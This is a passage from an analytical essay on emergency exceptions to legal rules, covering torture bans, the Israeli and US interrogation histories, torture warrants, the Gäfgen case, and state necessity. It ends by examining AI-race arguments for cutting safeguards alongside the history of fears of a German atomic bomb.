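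Precedent makes each later exception easier to approve, because the next official only has to argue that his case resembles the first, rather than argue for breaking the rule itself. Stories of success also make approval easier, even when they are misleading. In 1995 Philippine police tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker who revealed a plot to blow up eleven American airliners, and Dershowitz made the case famous as an argument for allowing torture. Luban objects that the police did not know of the plot when they began torturing him. Mayerfeld adds that the man talked after 67 days, and that the plot was also in computer files police had seized from his flat when they arrested him.

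### The ban as a model for other law

Waldron thinks an exception to the ban on torture would also damage other parts of the law. He calls the ban a legal "archetype", a rule that people also use as a model for a whole area of law. His clearest example is habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to make the authorities justify his detention before a court. It protects the people who use it and also stands for the law's general opposition to arbitrary imprisonment. He argues that the torture ban stands for the principle that the law may use force but may not rule by brutality.

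American judges do use the ban in this way. In 1952 the Supreme Court threw out a man's conviction because the police had pumped his stomach for drugs, a method it called "too close to the rack and the screw". Judges have made similar comparisons in cases about cruel punishments and forced confessions. Waldron says that if the government could lawfully torture even a few dozen prisoners, judges could no longer treat the rejection of brutality as a settled principle. They would have to say that the law sometimes permits brutality, and decide in each new case whether it did. He compares this to enforcing a single claim based on admitted fraud, after which no court could say that the law never assists fraud.

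This argument does not depend on torture being wrong in every imaginable case, and Waldron does not claim that it is. Osiel (2012), in *Is Torture Uniquely Degrading?*, accepts that the law forbids torture but objects that Waldron bases his defence of the ban on Ronald Dworkin's contested theory of law. Waldron's prediction can be tested without accepting that theory, and in the United States it came partly true. In 2006 Congress allowed special military courts to hear some statements that interrogators had coerced, and in 2009 it largely withdrew that permission. Ordinary American courts never began to accept confessions that police had beaten out of suspects.

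### Israel

Israel is the clearest case of a democracy that tried to permit some force and keep it within limits. In 1987 a commission led by Moshe Landau, a retired Supreme Court judge, examined the General Security Service, which interrogates terrorism suspects. The commission found that interrogators had lied to the courts for years about how they obtained confessions, and it wanted rules to govern interrogations.

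The *Report of the Landau Enquiry Commission of 1987* recommended that interrogators rely mainly on psychological pressure and deception. If these failed, it would allow a "moderate" degree of physical pressure, within limits set out in a secret section. An interrogator who kept to the limits could plead necessity if prosecuted. The commission thought necessity could cover a danger that might materialise at any moment, even if no attack was imminent. In a long conflict, such a danger is nearly always present. The government accepted the recommendations.

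Officials said that interrogators rarely used force, and JTA's *High Court in Israel to Hear Petitions on Shaking Prisoners* quotes a government spokesman as saying that they did so only in "very special instances". But *Torture and Abuse in Interrogation*, by the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem, says that the agency's interrogators routinely used methods amounting to ill-treatment or torture until the late 1990s. Luban, relying on the journalist Mark Bowden, says that interrogators were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives. There is no official count to compare with this figure, and Human Rights Watch complained that Israel would not disclose the guidelines. Former prisoners may exaggerate, but the state later admitted in court to using most of the methods they described.

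Supervision did little to restrain interrogators. In 1995 a prisoner died after interrogators shook him violently on 12 occasions in 12 hours. That August, according to Amnesty International, a committee of ministers ruled that violent shaking could continue.

The courts were cautious too. On 13 November 1996 the Supreme Court issued a temporary order against using force on a prisoner named Muhammad Hamdan, after the agency said it did not intend to use any at that stage. The next day the agency asked the court to lift the order, saying he had information that could prevent attacks. The judges looked at secret evidence and lifted it. They added that they were not permitting anything unlawful, but nobody had told them which methods the interrogators planned to use. Three days later the court refused to intervene for another prisoner, Khader Mubarak, and accepted the agency's explanations for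 putting a sack over his head and playing loud music while he waited.

The Supreme Court of Israel took a different view of these methods in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). The state was right that Israel faced a severe threat, as terrorist attacks had killed 121 people between January 1996 and May 1998. It also said that interrogations had prevented further bombings. Nine judges nevertheless held that the agency had no authority to shake suspects or make them crouch on their toes. It also had no authority to tie them for hours to a low, tilted chair with a sack over their heads and loud music playing, or to deprive them of sleep to break them.

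The judges ruled that the state could not use the necessity defence to justify standing instructions. They reasoned that necessity covers a person's improvised response to an unforeseen event, whereas an agency that writes directives is planning for events it expects. If the state wanted interrogators to use force, parliament would have to pass a law authorising it. But the court accepted that an interrogator who used force might still plead necessity afterwards. It was also prepared to treat the need to act as immediate even if the bomb would not go off for weeks, provided the explosion was certain and could not be prevented any other way.

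Interrogators still used force after the judgment, though apparently less often. B'Tselem and HaMoked, another Israeli human rights group, took testimony from 73 Palestinians arrested in 2005 and 2006, and reported that Israel openly admitted using "exceptional" methods in cases it labelled ticking bombs. Mayerfeld describes a 2007 report on eight Palestinians whom Israeli interrogators had tortured. In five of the cases the government replied with the same standard paragraph about serious attacks expected in the very near future, which shows how little officials had to say to claim an emergency. Prosecutors later charged four of those five men with crimes, but none with planning an attack due after his arrest. Eight cases are too few to give a general rate, and a lack of charges does not prove there was no plot.

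In 2017 and 2018 Israel's Supreme Court refused to order criminal investigations of interrogators in the cases of As'ad Abu Ghosh and Fares Tbeish, and accepted that the necessity defence could apply. In November 2025 the United Nations Committee against Torture expressed concern at reports of a de facto Israeli policy of organised and widespread torture, which it said had become much worse since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Many of those reports concern abuse by guards and soldiers who were not questioning anyone. The attack and the war that followed probably explain that abuse better than the 1987 exception does.

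The Israeli case is evidence that an official limit on force can fail to hold. Israel had written rules, senior officers who approved each use of force, ministers who supervised them and an independent court, yet its interrogators used force far more often than a reader of the Landau Commission's report would expect. The case does not show that the exception started the torture. Amnesty International says that Israeli forces widely practised torture in the 1970s and 1980s while denying it, and the commission says that the agency had internal instructions on physical coercion from the years after the 1967 war.

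### The United States

In the United States, the exception began as a set of legal opinions. On 7 February 2002, President George W. Bush accepted advice that the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people in wartime, did not cover prisoners from al-Qaeda or the Taliban. He said the armed forces would still treat them humanely and, as far as military necessity allowed, follow the conventions' principles, but his promise did not mention the CIA.

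On 1 August the Justice Department sent the White House a secret memo about the American law against torture. John Yoo wrote most of it and Jay Bybee signed it. The memo defined severe pain as pain like that of organ failure or death, wording that Yoo and Bybee had adapted from a law about medical emergencies. It added that necessity or self-defence might excuse an interrogator who caused such pain, and that the law could not constitutionally apply to interrogations the president had authorised. An interrogator whose conduct met the memo's definition of torture could therefore still invoke those defences and, if they failed, the president's power.

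The August memo was meant for the CIA. The Senate report later showed that the agency's programme never produced a real ticking-bomb case. Military officials soon wanted similar permission. In October 2002 Diane Beaver, a military lawyer at Guantánamo, wrote an opinion supporting harsher techniques there, including using a wet towel to make a prisoner feel he was suffocating. In December Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, approved some of the techniques, but not the towel. After military lawyers protested, he withdrew his approval in January 2003 and set up a working group. The group's report that April copied parts of the August memo word for word.

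By late 2003 American soldiers at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, were beating prisoners, threatening them with dogs, stripping and sexually humiliating them, and taking photographs. The government had never claimed that its exception applied there, because it accepted that the Geneva Conventions covered the war in Iraq. But some of the interrogators had served in Afghanistan or at Guantánamo. An Army investigation that Luban cites found that techniques had also spread by word of mouth, some through teams sent from Guantánamo to help. It concluded that nobody could establish how far they had spread.

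Instructions at the prison were vague. Intelligence officers told guards to make sure a prisoner had "a bad night", without saying how. The guards also saw CIA officers treat prisoners more harshly than they did, and remove the body of a man who had died under interrogation. Luban reports that by March 2005 military investigators had concluded or suspected that at least 26 prisoners in Iraq and Afghanistan had died in criminal homicides.

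President Bush blamed a few soldiers. This view has some support, since an independent panel that Rumsfeld appointed found that the abuses in the photographs were not part of any authorised interrogation. But in 2008 the Senate Armed Services Committee concluded that Rumsfeld's approval of harsh techniques at Guantánamo had contributed to their use in Afghanistan and Iraq. The copied passages and transferred interrogators support that conclusion. They explain the hooding, stress positions and use of dogs better than they explain the worst sexual abuse, which no memo had recommended.

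The ban came back in stages. The Justice Department withdrew the August memo after newspapers published it in 2004, but Luban noticed that the replacement left earlier approvals of particular techniques in place. In December 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners anywhere in the world. Government lawyers then decided that the CIA could still keep prisoners awake for days and slap them, and the agency did so until November 2007. Two days after becoming president in January 2009, Barack Obama ended the programme by ordering every agency to use only the methods in the Army's interrogation manual. Congress made that limit law in 2015.

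### Whether exceptions always spread

The prediction that an exception will spread is a causal claim and needs evidence. People have often predicted that a change in the law would lead to disaster, and been wrong. Israel and the United States provide some evidence, but they are only two countries, and writers discuss them because things went wrong. A government that tortured one prisoner in a real emergency and then stopped might leave no public record. Israel and the United States were also under attack from terrorists, and frightened, angry officials might have tortured prisoners even without an official exception.

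The American documents are the best evidence in either case, because readers can trace particular techniques and wording from one institution to another. They show that an exception written for a few important prisoners can spread to people nobody meant it to cover, but they cannot show how often this happens.

Some exceptions do stay narrow. The law has always allowed killing in self-defence, and this has not made murder acceptable. Elizabeth I's government tortured prisoners under royal warrants, but the practice never became part of ordinary criminal procedure. Waldron recalls that in 1628, when the king's council wanted to put the Duke of Buckingham's assassin on the rack, the judges unanimously refused. Torture under warrant had ended in England by the middle of that century.

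The self-defence exception probably stays narrow because killings are hard to hide. There is usually a body, and the killer has to explain himself to people who do not work with him and may go to prison if they don't believe him. Interrogators in a secret prison can describe the emergency themselves, and the prisoner cannot easily contradict them. This suggests that secrecy and weak review cause much of the damage, and that an exception more open to outside scrutiny might spread less. It would still produce false alarms, since honest reviewers made about 50 mistakes in the earlier calculation.

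The American recovery shows that a broken rule can be repaired. Within fourteen years of the August memo, Congress had made the rules on interrogation stricter than they were before the attacks of 2001. The recovery depended on leaked documents and photographs, on courts and elections, and on senators such as John McCain who knew what torture was like. It came too late for the prisoners, and prosecutors never charged the officials who wrote or approved the opinions.

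The older American law against torture was in force the whole time. Yoo and Bybee did not need to repeal it, because they could argue about what "severe" pain meant. The 2015 law is harder to get around this way because it limits interrogators to the methods in a published manual, which does not include waterboarding.

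## Who decides, and in what legal form

The American law of 2015 limits interrogators to published methods, but an official may one day believe that a bomb is about to go off and that those methods won't find it in time. Legislators have to decide beforehand what will happen to him if he tortures the prisoner and turns out to be right, because their decision affects what officials in that position will do.

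A state has at least five options for dealing with an official who tortures in an emergency. It can ban torture without exceptions and punish him like any other torturer. It can let a judge give him permission in advance. It can let him plead necessity at his trial, so that he goes free if the court agrees that he had no other way to avert a greater harm. It can keep the ban but expect him to break it openly and let the public decide whether to punish or forgive him. Or it can convict him but reduce his sentence because of the circumstances.

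| Design | Who decides | When | On what evidence | What the official risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban without exceptions | Legislators, for all cases at once | Before any emergency | General experience of torture and of emergencies | The normal penalty, even if he saves lives |
| Judge's warrant | A judge, at the official's request | Minutes or hours before the torture | What the official tells the judge, probably with nobody speaking for the prisoner | Very little, if he keeps to the warrant |
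| Necessity defence | The official, then a court | The official acts first; the court rules months or years later | What the official knew or reasonably believed, tested at trial | Conviction if the court rejects his plea |
| Open lawbreaking and public judgment | The official, then voters or their representatives | After he has admitted what he did | Whatever he and the government disclose | Anything from prison to public thanks, and he cannot know which |
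| Conviction with a reduced penalty | The official, then the sentencing court | After the act | The same facts, plus his motives and the pressure he was under | A criminal record and an uncertain sentence |

Some of these legal forms can be combined. Germany's ban has no exceptions, but its courts have reduced the penalty for officials who broke it.

Part of the case for a flat ban on torture is that legislators are better placed to judge than officials in an emergency. Buha, in *Rule Utilitarian and Deontologist Perspectives on Comparisons of Torture and Killing*, argues that words such as "imminence" and "catastrophe" are too vague to guide an official who must apply them quickly. Legislators can consider the likely mistakes calmly, and they may conclude that a rule with no exceptions does less harm. But a ban does nothing unless someone enforces it. Buha notes that 146 countries had ratified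 the *Convention against Torture* by May 2010, and cites an Amnesty International report that found torture in at least 132 countries in 2003.

### Permission in advance

Two months after the attacks of 11 September, Alan Dershowitz (2001) suggested in *Is There a Torturous Road to Justice?* that judges issue a "torture warrant" in each case. The warrant would allow specified, non-lethal methods, and prosecutors could not use the suspect's answers to convict him. Dershowitz admitted that officials given a limited power to torture tend to expand it. But he was sure they would torture in a real emergency whatever the law said, so he thought the only choice was whether they did so inside or outside the law.

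In *The Torture Warrant*, Dershowitz (2004) replied to critics who called him an advocate of torture that he was generally against it. But if officials do torture people, or would do so to stop a bomb, he wants someone to set limits, keep records and answer for the decision. He would accept written approval from a senior member of the government, but he prefers a judge, who is supposed to weigh liberty against security.

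Dershowitz, in *Warming Up to Torture*, says that a judge could issue a preliminary warrant within minutes and that a fuller review could follow. But in a few minutes a judge can check little beyond whether the official sounds certain, which an honestly mistaken official does too.

Dershowitz expects warrants to reduce torture, and he supports this with two surveillance examples. In the early 1960s, when the attorney general could authorise national security wiretaps without a judge, the Kennedy administration tapped Martin Luther King's telephones. Dershowitz thinks no judge today would approve such a flimsy request. In August 2001 the government was holding Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student with links to al-Qaeda, but its lawyers did not seek a national security warrant because they expected a judge to refuse. Both examples suggest that officials ask for less when they need a judge's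 approval. The Moussaoui case is awkward for Dershowitz because a search of Moussaoui's computer might have helped to uncover the September 11 plot, and some critics of warrants fear this kind of caution.

Dershowitz also says he cannot see how a warrant requirement could increase torture, since it only adds a check. That is true if officials would otherwise torture people without asking anyone. But under an enforced ban, an official who tortures someone risks prosecution for a serious crime, and a warrant removes that risk. The effect of warrants therefore depends on how well the state enforces its existing ban. In 2004 the United States was barely enforcing its own, which supports Dershowitz's description of the problem. It also weakens the case for his solution, because a government that had evaded a treaty and a criminal statute might also evade a warrant requirement.

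The literary scholar Elaine Scarry doubts that judges would refuse many requests. In *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz* (2004), she points to the American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents, which had refused one of about 25,000 requests in 25 years. Dershowitz answers that this figure leaves out the requests officials never made because they expected a refusal. He is right that the refusal rate doesn't measure deterrence, but a court that has approved nearly everything gives officials little reason to expect a refusal.

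Scarry also objects that warrants would give a legal shield to officials who obtained them, without making it easier to catch those who tortured people in secret because they had never applied or had been refused. According to *The Torturer's Apprentice*, a review of Dershowitz's work in The Nation, moving the burden from the individual officer to the court is part of the purpose. But the judge would not go to prison for a mistake either, so neither the officer nor the judge would have much to lose if the prisoner turned out to be innocent.

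### What the official stands to lose

Scarry thinks personal risk is useful because it makes an official test his own certainty. If he is sure enough to torture a prisoner, he should be sure enough to go to prison for it, and if he isn't, he should reconsider whether the prisoner knows anything. She also rejects the idea that officials need a promise of immunity before they will act. Many soldiers have died to save other people, so she sees no reason to assume that an official would let a city be destroyed to avoid prison.

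Some simple arithmetic shows how the designs differ on this point. Suppose an official would willingly serve ten years in prison to save the people in danger. Let *p* be the chance that torture will save them and *s* the sentence in years, and assume that nothing else restrains him. If conviction is certain, he will torture the prisoner only if:

10*p* > *s*

With a five-year sentence, he needs *p* to be above 50 per cent. With a one-year sentence, 10 per cent is enough. With a warrant, *s* is zero, so he will act on any chance, however small, unless the judge stops him.

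Suppose the official can plead necessity, and the court acquits him if the torture saves people and convicts him if it doesn't. He will then act if 10*p* > *s*(1 − *p*), so for a five-year sentence *p* must be above one-third. This rule is attractive because it punishes only mistakes, but real courts usually ask whether a defendant's belief was reasonable at the time. An official who made a reasonable mistake might therefore go free, and one who tortured on a wild guess might go to prison even if the guess was right.

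Scarry's test measures confidence rather than accuracy, so a fanatic passes it easily and a cautious official may fail it when he is right. It also works badly for very large disasters, because someone who would give his life to save a city may be willing to act on a tiny chance of disaster, as under the one percent doctrine. And it restrains only people who carry the risk themselves. A minister who can leave a junior officer to stand trial has no need to examine his own certainty.

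### Judgment after the event

The judge Richard Posner, whom Dershowitz quotes, preferred to keep the formal ban on the understanding that nobody would enforce it in extreme circumstances. He argued that if the law permits torture in defined situations, some officials will test how far the definitions stretch. Dershowitz replies that "extreme circumstances" can expand without limit, and that citizens cannot judge conduct they never hear about. He cites General Paul Aussaresses, who supervised torture during the Algerian war and described it in a book decades later. French prosecutors charged him with justifying the torture, not with carrying it out.

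In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Americans of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson's dissent raised a worry like Posner's. He reasoned that a military order lasts only as long as the emergency, but a judgment approving it leaves behind a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. Dershowitz answers that the court's open approval made the case notorious, so lawyers came to treat it as a mistake never to repeat. The Supreme Court disowned the decision only in 2018, long after the Army had removed more than 100,000 people from their homes.

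Jackson's argument counts against any system in which a judge declares the act lawful, whether through a warrant or the necessity defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that courts have to interpret the vague idea of a "greater evil" in each case, and may favour the security services over ordinary citizens when they do. In its 1999 judgment, Israel's Supreme Court tried to limit the problem by allowing the plea after the event but not as a basis for standing instructions. Even so, a court can test the plea only if prosecutors bring a case. If prosecutors regularly accept an agency's word that there was an emergency, its officers are in effect immune.

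Despite these dangers, Allhoff's *Torture Warrants, Self-Defense, and Necessity* argues that the necessity defence is the best legal treatment of a real ticking bomb. He rejects warrants because they could make abuse easier, and thinks the defence keeps officials accountable while still allowing for an extreme emergency. His view is more persuasive if trials actually happen.

Under the "extra-legal measures model", which the legal scholar Oren Gross published in 2003 and applied to torture the following year, the legal ban on torture remains absolute. An official may break it if he believes nothing else will save the public from a catastrophe, but he must openly admit what he has done. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve his conduct or hold him to the law. Even if people sympathise with him, they may require him to resign or make amends. Gross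 thinks that uncertainty about the public's verdict will make the official hesitate, and that an open debate will remind people that they share responsibility for what he did on their behalf.

At the start of the Civil War in 1861, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and navy without the approval of Congress, which alone had that power. In July he told Congress that he had acted from public necessity, "whether strictly legal or not", and trusted it to ratify what he had done. Congress did so in August. The episode shows that open lawbreaking followed by ratification can work. But everyone could see the war and the new regiments, while an interrogation is much easier to hide and its victim may be a foreigner with no vote.

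Gross's official resembles Walzer's leader with dirty hands, except that Gross gives the public a procedure for judging him. But the public may still be frightened when it judges him. After a bombing, voters might forgive almost anything an official did to a suspected bomber, and later officials would expect the same forgiveness. A jury that has heard both sides is probably a safer judge than a parliament in the week after an attack, although Gross's model could include a jury.

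### The Gäfgen case

In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, lured an eleven-year-old boy into his flat and suffocated him. He hid the body under a jetty at a pond about an hour's drive away and sent the boy's parents a ransom demand for one million euros. Police watched him collect the money and arrested him on the afternoon of 30 September. In his flat they found half the ransom and a note about planning the crime. Gäfgen told them that two other people were holding the boy in a hut by a lake.

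By the next morning Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, feared that the boy would die of cold and hunger if he was not already dead. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), Daschner ordered a detective to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain, and to have the pain inflicted if the threat failed. A specially trained officer would arrive by helicopter, and a police doctor had agreed to supervise. The heads of department working on the case had resisted this order several times because they wanted to keep questioning Gäfgen and to confront him with the boy's family. The detective made the threat, and about ten minutes later Gäfgen revealed where the body was.

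The Daschner case meets most of Luban's conditions for a ticking bomb. The police had the right man, he knew where the boy was, and the threat quickly made him tell the truth. But the threat could not have saved the boy, who had been dead for four days. Daschner had also overruled colleagues who thought there was another way, so he had weak grounds for calling the threat a last resort.

Gäfgen's trial court excluded everything he had told investigators after the threat, but it admitted the physical evidence they had found as a result, including the body. He then confessed again in court, and the judges sentenced him to life imprisonment.

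In December 2004 a Frankfurt court convicted the detective of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to it. The judges rejected the necessity defence because the German constitution protects human dignity absolutely and does not allow courts to weigh it against other interests. In sentencing, they counted in the men's favour that both had been exhausted and had wanted only to save the boy, and that Daschner had recorded and explained his order the same day. They counted against Daschner that he had not acted on impulse, since he had first given the order the evening before. The court fined the detective 3,600 euros and Daschner 10,800, but suspended both fines, so neither man had to pay unless he offended again. Daschner later became head of the police department for technology, logistics and administration.

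Gäfgen complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 3 of the convention forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. In June 2010 the court's Grand Chamber ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not severe enough to count as torture. The judges accepted that the officers were trying to save a child, but held that the ban has no exceptions and applies "irrespective of the conduct of the person concerned", even when someone's life is at risk or a public emergency threatens the nation.

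The judges then called the fines "almost token" and said such a punishment would not deter officials in future difficult situations. Given Daschner's new post, they also doubted that Germany had taken the offence seriously enough. In the earlier calculation, *s* was close to zero. The judges did not demand prison for the two officers, and they accepted that the case was unlike the brutal, concealed assaults for which they had recommended prison. So a state may reduce the penalty for an official who acted under terrible pressure, but not so far that the ban no longer deters officials.

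According to ECHR Blog's *Gäfgen Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010), the Grand Chamber split eleven to six both on the ill-treatment and on Gäfgen's separate complaint that his trial had been unfair, which he lost. In a partly dissenting opinion, some judges of the European Court of Human Rights (2010) asked what useful purpose the ruling served, since the German courts had already condemned the threat. The best answer is that those courts had imposed almost no penalty, so another official who read their judgment would have learned that such a threat was illegal but would be punished very lightly.

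Other critics attack the ban itself. The legal scholar Steven Greer, quoted in Strasbourg Observers (2020), says the case shows how a mistaken reading of a fundamental right can lead to "substantive injustice". His objection has some force if we imagine that the boy had been alive, because the boy too had a right not to suffer and die. The usual reply is that the state must never torture anyone, whereas its duty to rescue people extends only to what it can do lawfully. That reply is consistent, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks the boy's life should have counted for more. Other judges have still relied on the case. Strasbourg Observers found up to 324 later judgments of the court that refer to it, including 183 in connection with Article 3.

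An American court had reached a very different result in a similar case. According to Dershowitz, police arrested a kidnapper as he collected a ransom, then choked him and twisted his arm until he revealed where his accomplice was holding the victim. In *Leon v. Wainwright* (1984) a federal appeals court called the officers' conduct reasonable because they were trying to protect someone from injury or death. The question arose in the kidnapper's challenge to his conviction and the officers were not on trial, so the court approved their use of force without anyone having to plead necessity.

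### When the state itself may not survive

Courts have been less definite when a government claims that the whole state is in danger. In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court replied in July 1996 with a non-binding advisory opinion. It said that states must never target civilians, and called such basic rules of war "intransgressible". It concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether this held in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake.

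These two statements are hard to reconcile. If states may never break the rule protecting civilians, a threat to a state's survival should make no difference, at least to whether it may attack a city. The phrase also resembles Walzer's supreme emergency but is broader, because it could cover a state that would lose only its independence, a case Primoratz excludes.

The fourteen judges split evenly on this part of the opinion, and the president of the court, Mohammed Bedjaoui, cast the deciding vote. Three of the seven who voted against it thought that any use of nuclear weapons would be unlawful. Bedjaoui wrote that nobody should read the opinion as opening the door to their lawful use, and that a state's survival could not come before the survival of humanity. His warning is logically correct, since leaving a question open does not grant permission. In practice, though, the government that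 feared for its survival would have to answer the question first, and a court could review its answer only after the weapons had exploded.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with a smaller but more detailed case in 2006. A law passed the previous year allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. Parliament passed the law in response to the attacks of 11 September and to an incident in January 2003, when a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash it.

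The judges struck the law down, partly because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons for this purpose, a point on which the court later softened its view. Their main reason was the innocent people on board. By shooting down the aircraft, the state would treat the passengers and crew as mere objects, killing them to rescue others. The judges held that the constitution protects human life and dignity equally, however long a person has left to live. This was their reply to the government's supporters, who had argued that these people would die anyway. They also rejected as unrealistic the idea that anyone who boards an aircraft consents to being shot down.

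The judges also doubted the evidence. Organisations representing pilots and cabin crew had told the court that people on the ground would seldom know for certain what was happening on board. A crew might regain control after sending its last message, and in German airspace the minister would have only minutes to decide. So even the claim that the passengers were doomed would usually be a guess.

But the ban did not cover aircraft carrying only attackers. The judges said that the state could shoot these down because the attackers had chosen to create the danger and could end it by stopping. They did not decide whether citizens might have to give up their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state, since the law was not about such attacks. They also left open how a criminal court should treat a minister who ordered a plane shot down despite the ban.

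In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that he would give the order if there were no other way to protect the public. An association of fighter pilots advised its members to refuse. Gross wants an official to break the law as a last resort and face the consequences, but a minister who announces his intention beforehand, as Jung did, starts to turn an exceptional crime into a policy. The pilots, who would have had to fire, could not count on the public to forgive them. In 2013 the Constitutional Court, ruling on a related part of the law, held that the whole cabinet, not the defence minister alone, must make any decision to use the armed forces in such a disaster, even when time is short.

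### Necessity between states

States sometimes plead necessity against each other, as Bethmann Hollweg did when German troops entered Belgium. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the modern conditions for this plea in its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. International courts treat much of the articles' content as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty.

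Under Article 25, a state that has broken an international obligation can plead necessity only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger.
2. The act did not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
3. The obligation itself does not rule out the plea.
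4. The state did not contribute to the situation.

Under Article 26, necessity can never justify breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The bans on torture, genocide and aggression are peremptory norms. A government therefore cannot use Article 25 to defend torture, no matter how many people a bomb would kill.

The drafters had much less extreme cases in mind. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil before it reached the coast, and no state protested. The commission cites the bombing as an example of necessity. The danger was obvious, Britain had tried other methods, and nobody had a strong interest in preserving the leaking wreck.

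The first condition is stricter than the test of last resort described earlier, under which an alternative counts only if it has a comparable chance of success. According to the commission, a state cannot plead necessity if a lawful course was available, even one that was more expensive or less convenient. Bethmann Hollweg's plea would fail this condition for the reason Walzer gave. It would also fail the second, because the invasion took away the Belgians' independence for four years.

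The fourth condition prevents a state from benefiting from an emergency it helped to create. Without it, a government could neglect its defences or provoke a neighbour, then claim that the resulting danger released it from its promises. The commission says only a substantial contribution, not an incidental one, rules out the plea, because almost every government has done something that made a later crisis slightly worse. A state can lose the plea even if it did not intend the crisis.

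The International Court of Justice applied these ideas in 1997, when the articles were still a draft. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint project with Czechoslovakia to dam the Danube, saying the dams threatened its drinking water and the environment. The judges accepted that the environment could be an essential interest, but they found the dangers too uncertain or too distant, and found that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. They added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity in any case, because it had helped cause the situation. It had signed the treaty knowing about the environmental risks, and had at one point asked for the work to go faster.

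The judges also held that a state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. The state has to decide first, since it cannot wait years for a ruling in an emergency, but an outside body may later find that it broke the law. Even if the plea succeeds, under Article 27 the state must resume its obligations once the emergency ends, and it may have to pay for the damage it caused.

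Independent judges can still disagree about who caused an emergency. When Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, the government abandoned its promises to foreign gas companies, and several of them took it to arbitration. In 2005 the tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* rejected the plea of necessity, partly because Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. In 2006 another tribunal, in *LG&E v. Argentina*, excused the government for about seventeen months of the same crisis. It relied mainly on an emergency clause in the investment treaty, but it also thought Argentina met the conditions of Article 25, because the companies had not proved that the government caused the collapse.

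The outcomes differed partly because of who had to prove the contribution. It makes more sense to put that burden on the state, which has the records of its own decisions and is asking for the exception. The *CMS* tribunal also traced the crisis back through several Argentine governments to the 1980s. Because the plea belongs to the state rather than to any one government, a new government cannot escape the fourth condition by blaming its predecessors.

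## Judging the claim that a rival will build it anyway

A state that helped to cause an emergency may lose the plea of necessity. A similar moral objection applies to race arguments about AI, because the people who make them are usually building the technology they fear. When one of them speeds up, the others have a reason to follow. But a danger can be real even for someone who helped to create it, so the objection isn't decisive.

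People who use the AI race to argue for cutting safeguards are proposing to set aside the duty not to expose others to serious danger without their consent. They give three different reasons, and a good answer to one may not answer the other two.

### Three versions of the argument

In one version of the argument, a rival's victory would be catastrophic. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, argued that the United States must be the first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. He predicted that states that have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire AI that can do most mental work as well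 as people. President Trump's shorter version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, makes the case more carefully in *2028* (2026). It points out that dictatorships have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression. Powerful AI might let the Chinese Communist Party do without them.

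In another version of the claim, the technology is coming whatever we do, so our taking part adds little risk and may even reduce it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the more ambitious form of this claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that a careful company can bring the total risk below what it would be if the company did not exist, because competitors copy its safety methods and have to match its practices to attract staff. He adds that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

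Other people argue that building a powerful model before a rival does helps with defence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

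These arguments support different policies. Fear of a rival's victory is a reason to stay ahead, and the need for defence is a reason to have the technology, though perhaps not to have it first. The claim that AI is coming anyway is a reason to take part. None of them alone is a reason to drop a safeguard. A developer must also show that keeping the safeguard would make it lose the lead or the defence, which is premise 4 of the emergency argument.

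### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable when it began. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that uranium could be split, and Germany had some of the best nuclear scientists in the world. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, told the British government that a bomb was feasible. They had no evidence that Germany was building one, but thought it quite possible because the theory was public. No shelter would protect people from such a bomb, so they concluded that the best defence was being able to threaten retaliation with another.

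In 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build an atomic bomb. The Allies didn't know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission searched the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg and found that the Germans were far from having a weapon.

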